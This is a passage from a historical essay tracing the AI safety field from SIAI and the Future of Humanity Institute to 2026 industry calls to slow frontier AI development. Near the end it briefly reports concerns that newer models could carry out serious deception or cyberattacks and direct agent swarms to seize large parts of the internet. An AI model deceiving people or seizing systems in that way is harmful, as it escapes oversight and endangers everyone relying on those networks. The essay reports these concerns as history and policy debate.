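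The researchers changed their minds mostly because of laboratory results, and when they did, they could use arguments the transhumanists had already made.

SIAI was meanwhile becoming more respectable. When it sold the Summit to Singularity University in December 2012, it also agreed to change its name so that people wouldn't confuse the two organisations. It became MIRI in January 2013 and concentrated on mathematical research.

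The two groups first met properly in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The host was the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded the year before. The guests included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk, DeepMind's founders and both chairs of the AAAI panel. No journalists attended, and participants could not attribute remarks to one another, so there is little public record of the discussion. The meeting led to an open letter, signed by thousands of people, asking for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and to a $10 million donation from Musk for such research. The letter doesn't mention the Singularity or an intelligence explosion, which helps explain why so many researchers could sign it.

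Technical work that anybody could do with existing systems soon followed. In 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They asked, for example, how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase because its goal doesn't mention vases, or from covering up a mess instead of cleaning it. Hibbard and Yudkowsky's dispute about smiling faces concerned the same problem, but a student can test this version in an afternoon. Ough reports that Paul Christiano, one of the six, and Jan Leike had spent time at the Future of Humanity Institute before they helped to develop training from human feedback. Chatbot companies now use that method to make their models helpful. It is distantly related to Hibbard's plan to train machines on people's reactions.

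### What dropped out on the way

In its early years, the Oxford institute worked mainly on human enhancement, including an EU-funded project on improving cognition. It wound down most of this work in the early 2010s as AI began to improve. The change made sense for people who wanted to prevent catastrophes, because machine intelligence was advancing much faster than methods for making people cleverer.

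Concern about nanotechnology faded more quietly. Experts at the 2008 Oxford conference had rated it as likely as AI to cause extinction, but in *Superintelligence* it is mainly a tool that a machine might use against us. After thirty years without an assembler, few people wanted to spend a career on the earlier fears, though nobody had refuted them. Drexler himself turned to AI at Oxford and argued in 2019 that it would probably arrive as many specialised services instead of one agent, which is much closer to Hanson's view than to Bostrom's.

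The founders of AI safety had never given much support to James Hughes's programme of a basic income, licences and voters' control. Economists and researchers in the separate field of AI governance pursued his social questions instead. As a result, early safety researchers wrote in great detail about how a machine could learn what people want, but little about which people would decide.

Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, divide the study of existential risk into three waves. The first, which they date from Bostrom's 2002 paper, was transhumanist and "techno-utopian". The second came after 2009 with effective altruism and longtermism, which brought far more money. The third and most recent draws on disaster studies and environmental science to study how whole societies become fragile. Beard and Torres add that many scholars moved between waves without feeling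 that they had changed their minds. This description is fairer than the TESCREAL label because it records both what changed and what continued.

### The end of the Oxford institute

The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, just as governments and companies were hiring people to work on its subject. The university told Bostrom that it didn't have the capacity to manage the institute. He asked whether his racist 1996 email had played any part and was told that it hadn't. The timing partly supports this, since Oxford had imposed a hiring freeze in late 2020, more than two years before the email became public.

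Ough interviewed many of the staff, who mostly blamed the Faculty of Philosophy. They invented a unit of bureaucracy, "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant paid into their account. Some also blamed Bostrom. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, accused him in a 2021 resignation letter of delegating badly and neglecting relations with the university. The faculty declined to give its side, so this account comes almost entirely from the staff. Carla Cremer, a former scholar at the institute, thought much of the research had been poor. Dozens of former staff now work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies.

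### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies made a request that sounds like Joy's proposal of 2000. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures, repeated Good's argument, warning that the companies could be close to automating AI research and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control them. The signatories included Chris Olah, John Schulman and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, all of whom had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* ten years earlier.

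In September Amodei went further and called for companies to slow the improvement of their most capable models. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Amodei had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act independently for long or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He changed his mind because he thought the new ones could.

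| | Joy, April 2000 | Employees, July 2026 | Amodei, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | A computer scientist outside the fields he wanted to restrict | More than 1,100 people who work for AI companies | The head of one leading company, with support from the heads of its rivals |
| What would stop | The most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, for good | Nothing yet; they want the means to slow down automated AI research if necessary | Nothing for good; the best models would improve more slowly while safety work catches up |
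| How anyone would check | Inspections, an oath for scientists, and colleagues who report violations | The statement leaves this open | Outside evaluators inside each company, then shared standards, then international agreements |

The 2026 proposals are much more modest than Joy's, and their proponents have more power to carry them out. Unlike Joy, who had no laboratory to close, Amodei can slow his own company. He also has an interest in the outcome that Joy didn't have, because a slowdown agreed among the leading companies could protect their lead.

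Even the employees who signed differ widely on what they want, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Schulman would like the companies to design the arrangements themselves before the government gets involved. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than react in a panic.

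Like Joy's proposal, the new ones leave important details open. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026), any agreement would have to settle what triggers a slowdown, who certifies that companies are complying, and when the limits end. Amodei's evaluators would have access similar to that of employees, which is more than Joy's inspectors could have expected from a company in 2000. But they would be there by invitation, and they couldn't see what companies outside the agreement were doing.

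The old objections to Joy have also returned. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list as obstacles competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and opposition from President Trump, who doesn't want to lose ground to China. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares the situation with the 1975 Asilomar conference. It notes, much as Max More did in arguing against Joy, that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do.

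Amodei's timetable is a further difficulty. He thinks an extra year or two could reduce the risk substantially, but he also warns that within six to twelve months, without enough safeguards, AI could direct swarms of agents able to seize large parts of the internet. Only the first of his steps, the evaluators, could be completed in that time, because countries seldom negotiate a treaty that quickly, let alone a way to verify it.

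Hassabis backed Amodei and has proposed an industry body that would test new models and could coordinate a slowdown. In June 2026 he spoke at Stanford, where the first Singularity Summit had taken place twenty years earlier. He said that in ten years people would realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).
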